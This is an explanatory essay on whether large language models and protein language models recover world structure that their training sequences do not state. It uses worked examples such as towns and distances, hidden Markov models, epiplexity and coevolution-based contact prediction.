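# Whether large models learn structure in the world that their training text does not state

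## What it means to learn something the text does not say

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers build one by running it over a very large body of writing and repeatedly adjusting it to give more probability to what the writers actually wrote next. The finished model can answer questions, translate and write software, and researchers have argued for years about what it learned in training. It may hold little more than a compressed copy of its training text, or it may have recovered some of the structure of the world that the text describes, such as the layout of a country from thousands of scattered remarks about journeys. The same question comes up for models of other sequences, such as the moves of a board game or the amino acids in a protein.

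### Prediction, weights and activations

The pieces of text are *tokens*, mostly words and fragments of words. In a model of board games a token is a move, and in a model of proteins it is one amino acid. In *next-token prediction*, the model receives the tokens so far and outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary. A training algorithm then compares this output with the actual next token and computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. With logarithms to base 2, the penalty is 2 bits if that probability was 1/4, 1 bit if it was 1/2, and zero if it was 1. The algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, then moves on to more text.

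Learning to predict the next word can teach a model very different things. The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives some examples. To predict the word after "The square root of 4 is", a model needs a little arithmetic. A sentence that lists roses, dahlias and peonies and ends in "flowers" can teach it that all three belong to that category. A model that often sees "professor" followed by "he" may come to associate professors with men, so it learns writers' habits as well as facts.

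A network's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed once training ends. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes from the weights and a particular input, so they differ from one input to the next.

To find out whether a model has learned a rule or only *memorised* its training items, researchers test it on *held-out items*, which are cases kept out of training. A model that has only memorised a multiplication table up to 12 × 12 will fail on 13 × 14. Held-out items are the basic tool of the subject, though the results are less conclusive than one might hope.

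### Twenty towns

Suppose a model trains on a text about 20 towns, which make 190 pairs. The text gives the distance for 60 of those pairs and contains nothing else about where the towns lie.

Those 60 distances are *stated content*, which some training sequence gives outright, in whatever wording. The other 130 may be *deducible content*, which no sequence contains but which follows from stated content by logic or calculation. Whether they do follow depends on which 60 the text gives. For example, Arden and Bexley are 14 km apart, Corley is 13 km from Arden and 15 km from Bexley, and Denholm is 15 km from Arden and 13 km from Bexley. Corley and Denholm are then 4 km apart if they lie on the same side of the line through Arden and Bexley, and about 24 km apart if they lie on opposite sides. One more distance, from Denholm to a town that is already on the map and off that line, determines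 which side Denholm is on.

Mathematicians know exactly when a set of distances determines a layout. Twenty towns have 40 coordinates, but three numbers describe only the position and rotation of the whole map, so it takes at least 37 distances to stop the layout from bending. Flips like Denholm's can still be possible even then. *Sufficient conditions for 2-dimensional global rigidity* (Gu, Meng and colleagues, 2021) gives the conditions that rule them out, for four or more towns in no special alignment. The layout must stay rigid after the loss of any single distance, and the network of stated distances must stay connected after the loss of any two towns. A simpler condition also guarantees a unique layout, which is that splitting the network requires removing at least six towns. Sixty distances are just enough to build such a network, with six at each town. But a dozen towns have 66 pairs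 among them, so all 60 distances could fall within that dozen and leave the other eight towns unplaced.

Calculating the towns' positions is routine when every distance between them is available. Town 1 is placed at the origin. For any two other towns, *i* and *j*, the dot product of their positions is (d₁ᵢ² + d₁ⱼ² − dᵢⱼ²)/2, where dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. A standard matrix decomposition then turns the table of dot products into coordinates. In *Euclidean Distance Matrices*, Dokmanić, Parhizkar and colleagues (2015) applied this procedure to the train times, in minutes, between five Swiss cities. They got a recognisable map of Switzerland, although trains differ in speed and tracks bend around lakes and mountains. They had to rotate and rescale it before they could lay it over the real map.

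If a whole country is rotated, moved or mirrored on the map, all 190 distances between its towns stay the same. A text that gives only those distances therefore can't show which way is north or whether the map is mirrored. These facts are *unrecoverable content*, meaning that they could differ while the training text stayed the same. More distances or a bigger model would not help, but a different kind of sentence would. "Bexley lies due north of Arden" fixes the rotation, and "Corley lies east of the road between them" rules out the mirror image. What is unrecoverable thus depends on the text, and real language models learn from text that contains many statements about which way is north.

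Suppose the text also quotes the road signs at the exits of 15 of the towns. Each sign lists the three nearest towns, nearest first, but no sentence mentions this rule. A learner that picks up the rule can predict the signs in the remaining five towns, but logic does not guarantee that the prediction is right. The 15 quoted signs would fit equally well with a rule that made an exception for Denholm, one of the five, and listed the largest towns there instead. The nearest-towns rule is *inferable content*, which means that the text neither states nor strictly implies it, but it is the best explanation of a regularity in the sequences. A learner's *inductive bias* determines which rule it adopts when several fit. A learner biased towards short rules without exceptions would get these signs right, provided it also had the distances between the towns. The text leaves out many of the distances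 that the rule depends on, and a learner that had not calculated them would find little order in the signs.

The 130 distances can be deduced only if the towns lie on flat ground and the distances are measured in straight lines. If the text never mentions this, the learner has to infer the geometry. The 60 given distances provide evidence for it, since 60 random numbers would almost never fit a flat map of 20 towns. In an example this small, anyone can count how much content is deducible and how much has to be inferred, but nobody can do this for the training text of a large model.

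### Right answers, representation and use

Suppose the model gives the distance between Corley and Denholm correctly. People conclude from results like this that the model gives right answers, that it represents the layout internally, and that it uses this representation to produce the answers. They often treat these three conclusions as one.

A system can give right answers with very little internal structure. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, point out that one could easily program a perfect predictor of tic-tac-toe boards as a look-up table from move sequences to boards, and that it would be unhelpful to call this a model of the game. Structure makes a difference when a new case comes up. If a 21st town is added with stated distances to three others that do not lie in a line, anyone with a map can calculate its distances to the remaining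 17, but a look-up table of the old 190 distances cannot supply them.

A model that does well on held-out items isn't just looking up memorized answers, but it may still rely on a shortcut. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, describes a network that learned to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs. The malignant lesions more often had a ruler beside them, and the network had learned to treat rulers as a sign of cancer. Held-out photographs from the same collection would show the same pattern, so a good score on them would not have revealed the problem.

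The most common way to test whether a model's activations represent the layout is to fit a *linear probe*. Researchers run the model on each town's name and record the activations **h** at some layer. Using some of the towns, they fit coefficients **w** and a constant *b* so that ŷ = **w**·**h** + b is as close as possible to, say, the town's true east–west position. They then score the probe on the remaining towns, usually with R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)², where y is the true position and ȳ the mean position. R² is 1 if every prediction is exact and 0 if the probe does no better than guessing the mean every time. If the positions have a variance of 100 km² and the probe's squared errors average 10 km², R² is 0.9.

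Researchers deliberately keep the probe simple. If the activations stored only the 60 stated distances, a powerful enough probe could calculate the towns' positions itself, and the model would wrongly get the credit. Mitchell raises this worry in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* about a model of the board game Othello. Even a linear probe adds information, because the experimenter fits it to true coordinates with north at the top, and a linear formula can rotate and mirror the layout. In the town example, a high R² for latitude would therefore be evidence that the model represents the shape of the country, but not that it represents which direction is north.

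Li and colleagues add two conditions. First, an equally simple function of the model's input must not recover the structure, because then the structure was already there before the model computed anything. This matters for language, where counts of which words appear near each other contain rough geographic information. Second, the structure must not merely restate the output that the training task required.

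A representation can meet all these conditions without the network using it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes networks from which probes could read a property well above chance, although the property was random noise with respect to the task. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about probes in general in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks. To show that a network uses a representation, researchers need a *causal intervention*, in which they change the activations and check whether the output changes as predicted. In an early case from 2017, which Li and colleagues retell, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. A single unit tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote favourable text when the researchers held that unit at one and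 unfavourable text when they held it at zero.

Two experiments from 2026 distinguish representing a structure from using it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned unrelated words to the cells of a grid and gave language models a long list of words produced by wandering between neighbouring cells. The prompt never mentioned a grid, but the models' activations for neighbouring words moved closer together until they mirrored it. The models then saw a few example pairs, each linking a word to the one two cells further down, and had to complete the pair for a new word. Models with publicly available weights got about 40 per cent right on a 4-by-4 grid and struggled throughout. Some of the same models passed 75 per cent when the researchers gave them the coordinates of every word, so the rule itself was not the main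 obstacle. The paper calls a representation like this *inert*. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, leading models of 2025, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy also fell sharply on grids.

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, found a way to wake such representations up. They put up to 32 solved examples in front of the question, each from a grid with its words in different places. Accuracy rose. A probe for which words were neighbours did no better than before, so the internal map had not improved. Yet erasing the map from the activations, compared with erasing unrelated directions, now did more damage than it had without the examples. (Both teams specified the move through pairs of words. As Matsutani and colleagues note, "right" changes its meaning when one rotates or mirrors the grid,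 which is the problem of north again.)

A *world model* is an internal representation that mirrors the states and rules of what the sequences are about, and that the model uses. The term is used loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) finds it applied to video generators and learned simulators as well.

### The positions, and what hangs on them

One view is that language models reproduce patterns of wording. Emily Bender and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" for this view in 2021. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that text is a projection of the world and that a model which learns to predict text well recovers the causes behind it. A third view is that models hold many partial rules of thumb, which work in most cases and sometimes contradict one another. In the example of the 20 towns, the text states 60 of the 190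 distances. A model that reproduces wording would get those 60 right and guess the others, while a model with a map would get all 190 right. A model that uses rules of thumb would get most of them right but might give distances between three towns that cannot form a triangle.

In a 2022 survey, language-processing researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. In 2025, Mitchell and Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* both leaned towards the view that models learn rules of thumb. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) still describes the dispute as central to the field.

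Whether a model has learned structure or a bundle of rules matters for questions that nobody has written about, such as how two drugs interact when no one has yet combined them. It hardly matters when the answer has been written down, since a user can check the model against the source. On a new question, a model that holds the relevant structure and uses it has a fair chance of being right. A model that relies on a bundle of rules will do well until it meets a question that none of its rules cover, and its answer will read just as fluently then. For example, Quanta Magazine reports that one model gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan, but its performance collapsed when researchers blocked 1 per cent of the streets at random.

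Even a perfect internal map does not help with unrecoverable content. A model that has learned only the distances between the 20 towns can still answer if asked which is northernmost, but its answer will be a guess.

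## How prediction can force a model to recover hidden causes, and where this stops

Next-token training pushes a model to infer something unstated only when that improves its predictions, because it does not directly reward learning a map or a rule. A very small example shows this effect and how quickly it fades.

### A source with two hidden states

Suppose a source is always in state 1 or state 2 and prints one letter at a time, either A or B. It prints A with probability 0.8 in state 1 and 0.2 in state 2. After each letter, it switches states with probability 0.1. A reader sees only the letters. Statisticians call this kind of source a *hidden Markov model*.

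Before the first letter, the two states are equally likely. If the letter is an A, Bayes' rule raises the probability of state 1 to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. The source may then have switched, which lowers this to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The probability that the next letter is an A is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644. After a second A, the same steps give a probability of 0.84 for state 1 and 0.70 for a third A.

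Simpler methods do worse. Counting letters fails because order matters. The chance of an A is 0.46 after A and then B, but 0.54 after B and then A. The average loss is 1 bit per letter for a predictor that gives A and B equal probability, 0.939 bits for one that uses only the last letter, and 0.921 bits for one that uses the last two. The best predictor keeps only one number, the probability of state 1, and updates it after every letter, however long the sequence is.

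This number is a *belief state*. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as any summary of the tokens so far that predicts the whole future as well as the full history does. The best predictor thus tracks something that the source never outputs. Contact between two amino acids in a folded protein is a similar hidden cause, since it leaves correlated changes in the sequences.

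The predictor can't recover everything about the source. However many As it sees in a row, it never assigns more than 0.87 probability to the source being in state 1 for the next letter, because the source might have just switched. Swapping the names of the two states wouldn't change the letters, so the predictor can't recover the names from them.

### Belief states inside transformers

The best predictor has to track the state, but a trained network may not be the best predictor. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for belief states in small *transformers*, the type of network behind today's large language models. They started from the update rule η′ = ηT / (ηT**1**), where η is the list of state probabilities, T is a table for the token just printed, and **1** is a column of ones. The division makes the new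 probabilities add up to 1. Each entry of T gives the probability of printing that token while moving from one particular state to another. In the two-state example, the table for A has rows (0.72, 0.08) and (0.02, 0.18). Multiplying even odds, (0.5, 0.5), by this table gives (0.37, 0.13), which rescales to the 0.74 and 0.26 found above.

Their first source had three states, so each belief is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. The beliefs that can occur form a fractal inside the triangle. A linear probe on the network's 64 final activations reproduced this fractal, including on the 80 per cent of cases the researchers had held out from the fitting. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the probe's output collapsed to a point in the middle.

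This source's belief states and next-token probabilities are linear transformations of each other, so the probe may have picked up only the output that training required. A second source avoids this problem. It generates two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer can be in 36 different belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit and differ only about later ones. Distances between the network's representations of these states tracked the distances between the states themselves (R² = 0.95) much better than the distances between their next-bit probabilities (R² = 0.31), so the network had kept information that did not help it predict the next token. The researchers had to combine the activations of all layers to find this information because the last layer no longer held these distinctions.

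Text has many causes at once, and the number of possible combinations grows rapidly with each added cause. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five small processes side by side and turned each set of five outputs into one of 432 arbitrary tokens. Tracking every combination of hidden states takes 242 numbers, while tracking each process separately takes ten and loses no information if the processes are independent. In a network trained on these tokens, 11 dimensions held 95 per cent of the variation in activations, and much wider networks also strongly tended towards the compact form. The researchers then replaced some tokens at random, so that separate tracking would lose information. The networks' activations still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and under heavy noise they expanded again only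 later. This suggests an inductive bias towards representing the world as independent parts, which helps when the parts are independent but reduces accuracy when they are not.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extended this to sources that react to each other's output, and tested whether the network uses its beliefs. They replaced the activations that carried the belief about one source with those from a different sequence. The predictions moved about 98 per cent of the way to what the new belief implies, although some other processes resisted this kind of steering. They also proved that any two intertwined sequences can be described as two agents responding to each other. Finding what look like two agents inside a network is therefore weak evidence that two agents produced the data.

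All of these networks were trained only on artificial sequences. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead gave six pretrained language models prompts of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. Probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, and moving the activations towards another belief shifted the predictions accordingly. The scores somewhat overstate the models' performance. Sequences with almost no memory also gave high values for most types of source, and one of the larger models typically predicted only about as well as a method that uses only the last three to five letters. The interventions may also have worked by changing the next-letter probabilities that every belief contains.

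Nobody has a list of the hidden causes behind ordinary prose, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known one. While a language model wrote normal-looking text, Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight directions arranged in a ring, switching from time to time to a neighbouring direction. A small model trained from scratch on the text tracked the active direction with an R² of 0.49 and identified it correctly 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for an ideal observer. A control model trained on text whose directions changed in no particular order reached an R² of 0.41, so most of the score came from recognising the eight directions and only a little from knowing the ring. The evidence from unaltered text is even weaker. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched a 9-billion-weight model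 and found 13 candidate belief geometries. Five predicted the next token better than any single feature did, and only one of those five also did well when Levinson used it to steer the model.

Networks that predict equally well can store the hidden state in different ways. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes networks that predict the steps of a random walker that must reach a fixed point on a grid by a deadline. Transformers represented the walker's position and the time in a separate, readable stage. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads tokens one by one, predicted just as well without such a stage.

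### Predicting a writer

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the best-known informal version of the argument, which is Ilya Sutskever's. Near the end of a murder mystery, the text names the culprit. Sutskever argues that a model that can predict the name must have worked out who did it from the evidence. With eight equally likely suspects, solving the case reduces the prediction loss on the name from 3 bits to nearly zero. Finzi and colleagues point out that the novelist may never have solved the case, because a novelist can choose the murderer first and invent the clues afterwards.

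A model could predict the culprit's name well without working it out from the clues, by learning that the culprit in such books is rarely the first suspect or by memorising a review that gives away the ending. Three bits is also a very small part of the loss on a whole novel, and training will first reduce the loss in many easier ways.

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argues more generally that predicting text can be harder than writing it, and concludes that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". For example, the internet probably contains a list in which each line gives a product of two primes, followed by the primes. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a model that reads from left to right has to factor the product to predict the primes. The model also has to predict which mistakes people will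 make, and to produce in one go the probabilities for a sentence that someone polished for hours.

Some readers objected to that last step. One replied that the task of being human isn't capped at human intelligence either, since smarter people do better at most things people attempt. Defenders took the sentence to mean only that the training objective keeps rewarding better prediction beyond the human level, and the critics accepted that. But rewarding a network for factoring large numbers doesn't make it able to factor them, and Yudkowsky didn't expect GPT to succeed at this.

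### Epiplexity

What a predictor can learn from data thus depends on how much computing it can do. Finzi and colleagues built a measure around this. Consider all programs that assign probabilities to a dataset X and run within a time limit T, and let P* be the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to write down the data with the program's help. For P*, the first term is called the *epiplexity* S_T(X) and the second is called the *time-bounded entropy* H_T(X). Epiplexity is the structure that an observer with this much computing power can extract, and time-bounded entropy is what still looks random to that observer. Coin flips have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, while the sequence 010101… has almost none of either.

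Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from neural networks in training. The simpler of their two methods adds up, over all training items Zᵢ, how much worse the network did when it first met the item than the finished network does:

Σ (log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ)),

where Pᵢ is the network just before it trains on item i and P_M is the final network. On a graph this is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 5 to 3 bits per token over a million tokens and then stays flat, the estimate is a million bits. The step from this area to the length of a program is heuristic. A more rigorous method, which encodes how a second network learns from the first, usually gives values several times smaller but ranks datasets in much the same way.

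Their experiments use *elementary cellular automata*, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, and each is a very short program. The researchers gave language models a random row of 64 cells and had them predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so after 48 steps the original row has only moved sideways, and the models learned this almost at once. Under rule 30, they made no progress, and the measured epiplexity was zero. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as the models learned more structure. A learner that sees only the distant results of a hidden cause may therefore be unable to recover it, even when the cause is simple and deterministic.

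In another experiment, the predictor had to do more computation than the generator. The data came from running rule 30 for four steps on a row of 32 cells, with some of the starting cells hidden from the model. With three cells hidden, there are eight possible starting rows. Each cell of the result rules some of them out, and once only one row remains, it determines the rest of the result. The total loss should therefore settle at 3 bits, or one bit per hidden cell in general, and it did. Computing the result takes one run of the rule, but the training effort grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as expected if the model tries every possible starting row. Hiding cells raised the epiplexity as long as there were few enough hidden cells for the model to learn the task.

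An easier version used random Markov chains, in which each of eight symbols has its own probabilities for the next symbol. The model received the table of these probabilities with some rows masked, followed by 512 symbols from the chain. It could look up the probabilities in the visible rows, but had to estimate the masked ones from the symbols so far, which the generator never does. Models first learned to use the table and later learned to estimate. Epiplexity was higher when they needed both skills than when the table was complete or missing.

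Even the order of the data affects what a model learns. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written either as moves followed by the final position, or as the position followed by the moves. The second order is harder because the model has to infer the moves that led to the position. It gave a higher loss and a higher epiplexity, and models trained on it were clearly better at judging which side was ahead in a new position.

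A predictor may also learn structure that isn't in the rule. In the Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton, a few lines of code produce patterns that travel, blink and collide. An observer with enough computing power can run the rule, but one with less will predict better after learning a catalogue of these patterns and their collisions, which is a longer program than the rule. Finzi and colleagues argue this but do not prove it, though they did see something similar with rule 54. Models that predicted the final row directly gained epiplexity as their computing power grew. Above a certain level of computing power, models that wrote out the intermediate rows suddenly did better, probably because they had learned to run the rule, and the epiplexity dropped sharply.

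A network may predict well from higher-level regularities without ever finding the underlying law, which complicates the idea that prediction recovers hidden causes. This could also happen with models of planetary motion. Epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns from data, whatever that structure is about, so it is not a count of truths about the world.

### A ceiling on what training can extract

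Information theory sets a firm limit. Let W be the facts about the world that might have been otherwise. The *mutual information* I(W; data) is the average number of bits by which the data reduce an ideal observer's uncertainty about W. In the two-state example, the first letter carries 0.28 bits about the state that printed it. If the facts influence a model's weights only through its training data, then

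I(W; weights) ≤ I(W; data).

This is the *data processing inequality*. The distances between the twenty towns carry no information about which way is north, so the left-hand side is also zero, whatever the training method.

The condition is easy to break in practice. Designers who know some physics may build it into the network, and developers may keep whichever version scores best on questions whose answers they know. Human ratings of a model's replies also add facts. The inequality holds again if all of this is counted as data. It applies to averages over the ways the world might have been, so a model can still be right by luck.

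AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learned chess from the rules alone, without human games. The rules fit on a page, yet training produced megabytes of useful weights. This is consistent with the limit because mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. For that observer, the rules already determine which moves are best, just as enough stated distances determine the remaining ones. Working out what follows from the data takes computation but no further information. Training puts some of these consequences in a form that a limited machine can use, and epiplexity measures structure of this kind. A directory of random telephone numbers contains a great deal of information about the world but has almost no epiplexity, while the output of rule 54 has high epiplexity but contains almost no information about the world if the rule is known in advance and the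 starting rows are random.

### Whether form can teach meaning

In linguistics, Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on linguistic form has "a priori no way to learn meaning". They define meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. On their view, a system can't learn this relation from training text alone because the text contains the forms but not the intentions.

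In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and one day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. Then the other islander describes a newly invented coconut catapult and asks how to improve it, and later asks how to fight off a bear with sticks. The octopus can't usefully answer either question because it has no idea what coconuts, sticks or bears are.

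The two-state source suggests a reply to the octopus argument. The best predictor of its letters tracks the hidden state that produces them, even though the letters, like the islanders' words, show only one side of a relation. A speaker's intention is also a hidden cause of the words, and a model can infer it to the extent that it affects them. The octopus also has less data than a large language model. Two islanders will rarely have discussed bears, whereas the model's training text contains many accounts of bears, sticks and people who fought bears with sticks.

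In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) argues that language models have both *inferential* semantics, the relations between expressions (a car is a vehicle), and *referential* semantics, the relation between expressions and the world. The main evidence is that researchers can line up the word representations of two languages without a dictionary because the two sets have a similar shape, and that the representations of language models also resemble those of image models. Søgaard argues that this would not work if models learned only relations among forms.

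The example of the towns shows the limits of this reply. Someone who has only the distances between towns can draw their layout, then turn it and flip it over a satellite photograph until it fits. If the pattern is irregular enough, only one position fits, and every name lands on the right town. But the distances don't show which way is north, and without the photograph the names aren't connected to anything outside the text. Søgaard accepts a similar limit, and calls reference to a representation of the world *weak* to distinguish it from reference to the world itself. Søgaard also thinks that some words refer because of their history. A name can refer to a person because somebody gave it to that person and others passed it on, and a model that learns from their writing may inherit the link. On that view, the octopus could refer to coconuts without being able to recognise one, though it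 still couldn't help with the bear.

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), William Merrill, Yoav Goldberg and colleagues put the sceptical case in mathematical form. Their learner has more help than ordinary text provides, because it can find out whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. It must represent expressions in a way that shows which ones mean the same. The learner can succeed if each expression keeps the same value in every context, as in arithmetic without variables. It goes through all expressions in a fixed order and represents each one by the first that equals it, so "2 + 2" and "3 + 1" get the same representation.

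This fails for languages with variables, because two expressions then mean the same only if they agree in every context, and there may be infinitely many contexts. For example, "n" and "the smaller of n and M", where M is a very large number, agree for every n up to M. A learner has to stop after finitely many questions, and for any learner there is a language in which two expressions differ only in contexts it did not ask about. So no general procedure can work for all such languages.

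The proof is sound, but it sets a very high standard. The learner must be exactly right for every language in the class, including those with an exception in a case nobody has checked. As with the road signs, a suitable inductive bias can lead a learner to the right rule, and children, who also learn from finitely many examples, depend on one too. Text also contains more than answers to questions about equality. For example, a programming manual can state in one sentence what "the smaller of" does for every pair of numbers.

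## How protein language models find structure in sequences alone

Protein language models are trained only on sequences of letters, but the proteins those letters represent have physical shapes that laboratories can measure. Researchers can therefore check whether a model has recovered information about shape that is not written in any sequence.

A protein is a chain of *amino acids*, of which there are 20 common kinds. Biologists write it as a string of letters, one per amino acid. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which brings together amino acids that are far apart along the chain. Two positions are in *contact* if they lie within about 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of each other in the folded protein. For a protein with L positions, the *contact map* is an L-by-L table with a 1 for every pair in contact and a 0 for every other pair. Like the distances between the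 twenty towns, the contact map greatly narrows down the protein's shape but fits the mirror image equally well.

### From folding to correlated letters

Suppose that positions 30 and 95 of a protein touch. Position 30 holds positively charged lysine (K) and position 95 holds negatively charged glutamate (E), so the two attract each other and stabilise the fold. If a mutation changes the K to an E, the two negative charges repel each other, the protein folds less reliably, and organisms with the mutation leave fewer descendants. A second mutation that changes the E at position 95 to a K restores the attraction. After millions of years, most surviving lineages have opposite charges at these positions.

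Biologists line up related proteins from many species in a *multiple sequence alignment*, with one sequence per row and one position per column. When two columns, say 30 and 95, vary together, which is called *coevolution*, a model can predict one better by using the other. Such patterns can reflect a protein's structure because folding affected which mutations survived, and therefore which sequences biologists can collect.

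Suppose that in an alignment of 100 sequences, positions 30 and 95 are KE 40 times, EK 40 times, KK 10 times and EE 10 times. Each column is half K and half E, so a predictor that ignores position 30 has an average loss of 1 bit at position 95. A predictor that has learned the correlation gives the opposite charge a probability of 0.8, and its average loss is 0.72 bits. Training rewards a model for this 0.28-bit reduction in loss.

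Correlation is an unreliable sign of contact because it spreads. Let position 140 also touch position 95, with the same preference for opposite charges, but lie nowhere near position 30. Positions 30 and 140 then have equal charges in 68 per cent of sequences (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) instead of 50 per cent. A *Potts model* separates direct from indirect correlations. It gives a sequence x the probability

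P(x) = (1/Z) exp( Σᵢ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) ).

The *fields* hᵢ describe which amino acids position i favours, the *couplings* Jᵢⱼ describe which combinations positions i and j favour, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A program adjusts the fields and couplings until the model reproduces how often each amino acid and each pair occurs in the alignment. In the example, the fields are zero, and the coupling between positions 30 and 95 is +0.69 for opposite charges and −0.69 for equal ones. For these two positions alone, the four combinations have weights of 2, 2, 0.5 and 0.5. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Positions 95 and 140 get the same couplings, while positions 30 and 140 get none, because the two direct couplings already account for the 68 per cent.

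To predict contacts, researchers score each pair of positions i and j as √(Σ Jᵢⱼ(a,b)²), summed over all amino acids a and b, and correct for positions that score highly with every other position. They usually take the L or L/2 highest-scoring pairs at least 24 positions apart along the chain. The *precision* is the share of these pairs that are real contacts.

### One model for all families

A protein language model trains on unaligned sequences from all families of proteins, whereas a Potts model needs a separate alignment for each family. Rives, Meier and colleagues (2021), in *Biological structure and function emerge from scaling unsupervised learning*, used up to 250 million sequences with 86 billion amino acids. They hid some amino acids in each sequence and trained a transformer to predict them from the rest. Unlike next-token prediction, this *masked* prediction lets the network use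 the amino acids on both sides of a gap.

The researchers then fitted linear projections to predict contacts from the activations for pairs of positions, and tested them on types of fold left out of the fitting. Precision over the top L pairs was 8 per cent for an untrained network and 43 per cent for the best trained one, ESM-1b, which has 650 million weights. A standard Potts program reached 33 per cent. The untrained network's low score shows that the projections alone did not account for ESM-1b's precision.

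A more direct method uses *attention*. Each of a transformer's attention heads computes a number for every pair of positions, which determines how much one position draws on the other. *BERTology Meets Biology* (2021) reported that attention connects amino acids that are far apart along the chain but close in the fold. In *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners* (2020), Rao, Meier and colleagues used attention to predict contacts. They fitted a weighted sum of the numbers from all 660 heads of ESM-1b to the known contacts of 20 proteins, with a penalty that set the weights of all but 102 heads to zero. On 14,842 other proteins, precision over the top L pairs was 41.1 per cent. Gremlin, a leading Potts program, reached 31.3 per cent with alignments built from ESM-1b's training sequences and 39.3 per cent with larger, carefully prepared ones.

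The 20 known structures contributed little. With only one, precision was still 39.2 per cent, although some choices of protein gave much worse results. When Rao and colleagues used no known structures and fitted the sum to Gremlin's predictions instead of real contacts, precision was 39.9 per cent.

Most of the false contacts were within a few positions of a real one. In one exception, the protein works as a pair of identical chains, and the model had marked positions that touch between the two chains. This suggests that the attention heads track which positions coevolve, whatever the reason, and that these positions are usually close together within a single chain.

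### Whether larger models still help

In *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic-level protein structure with a language model*, Lin, Akin and colleagues (2023) trained ESM-2, a family of models with 8 million to 15 billion weights, on about 65 million different protein sequences. They used *perplexity* to measure how well the models predicted hidden amino acids. Perplexity is roughly the number of amino acids a model is choosing among, so it is 1 for a perfect model and 20 for random guessing. It fell from 10.45 for the smallest model to 6.37 for the largest (from 3.4 to 2.7 bits per amino acid).

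The researchers trained another network to predict atomic coordinates from ESM-2's activations. They scored the predictions by TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1, where a score above 0.5 indicates the right overall fold. The largest model scored 0.72 on a set of recently solved proteins and 0.55 on a harder set from a prediction contest, which were 14 and 17 per cent higher than the scores of a model with a hundredth of the weights. Models with lower perplexity predicted structure more accurately, with correlations of −1.00 and −0.99 on the two sets.

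Scores like these partly reflect the solved structures used for fitting. This applies even more to ESMFold, the complete structure predictor that Lin and colleagues built on ESM-2. They trained its upper part on about 325,000 experimental structures and 12 million structures predicted by AlphaFold2, which was itself trained on solved structures. The contact results are therefore better evidence of what a model can learn from sequences alone.

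Lin and colleagues found that the benefit of a larger model also depends on how many relatives a protein has in the training data. Contact precision levelled off in fairly small models for proteins with many relatives, but was still rising at 15 billion weights for those with few.

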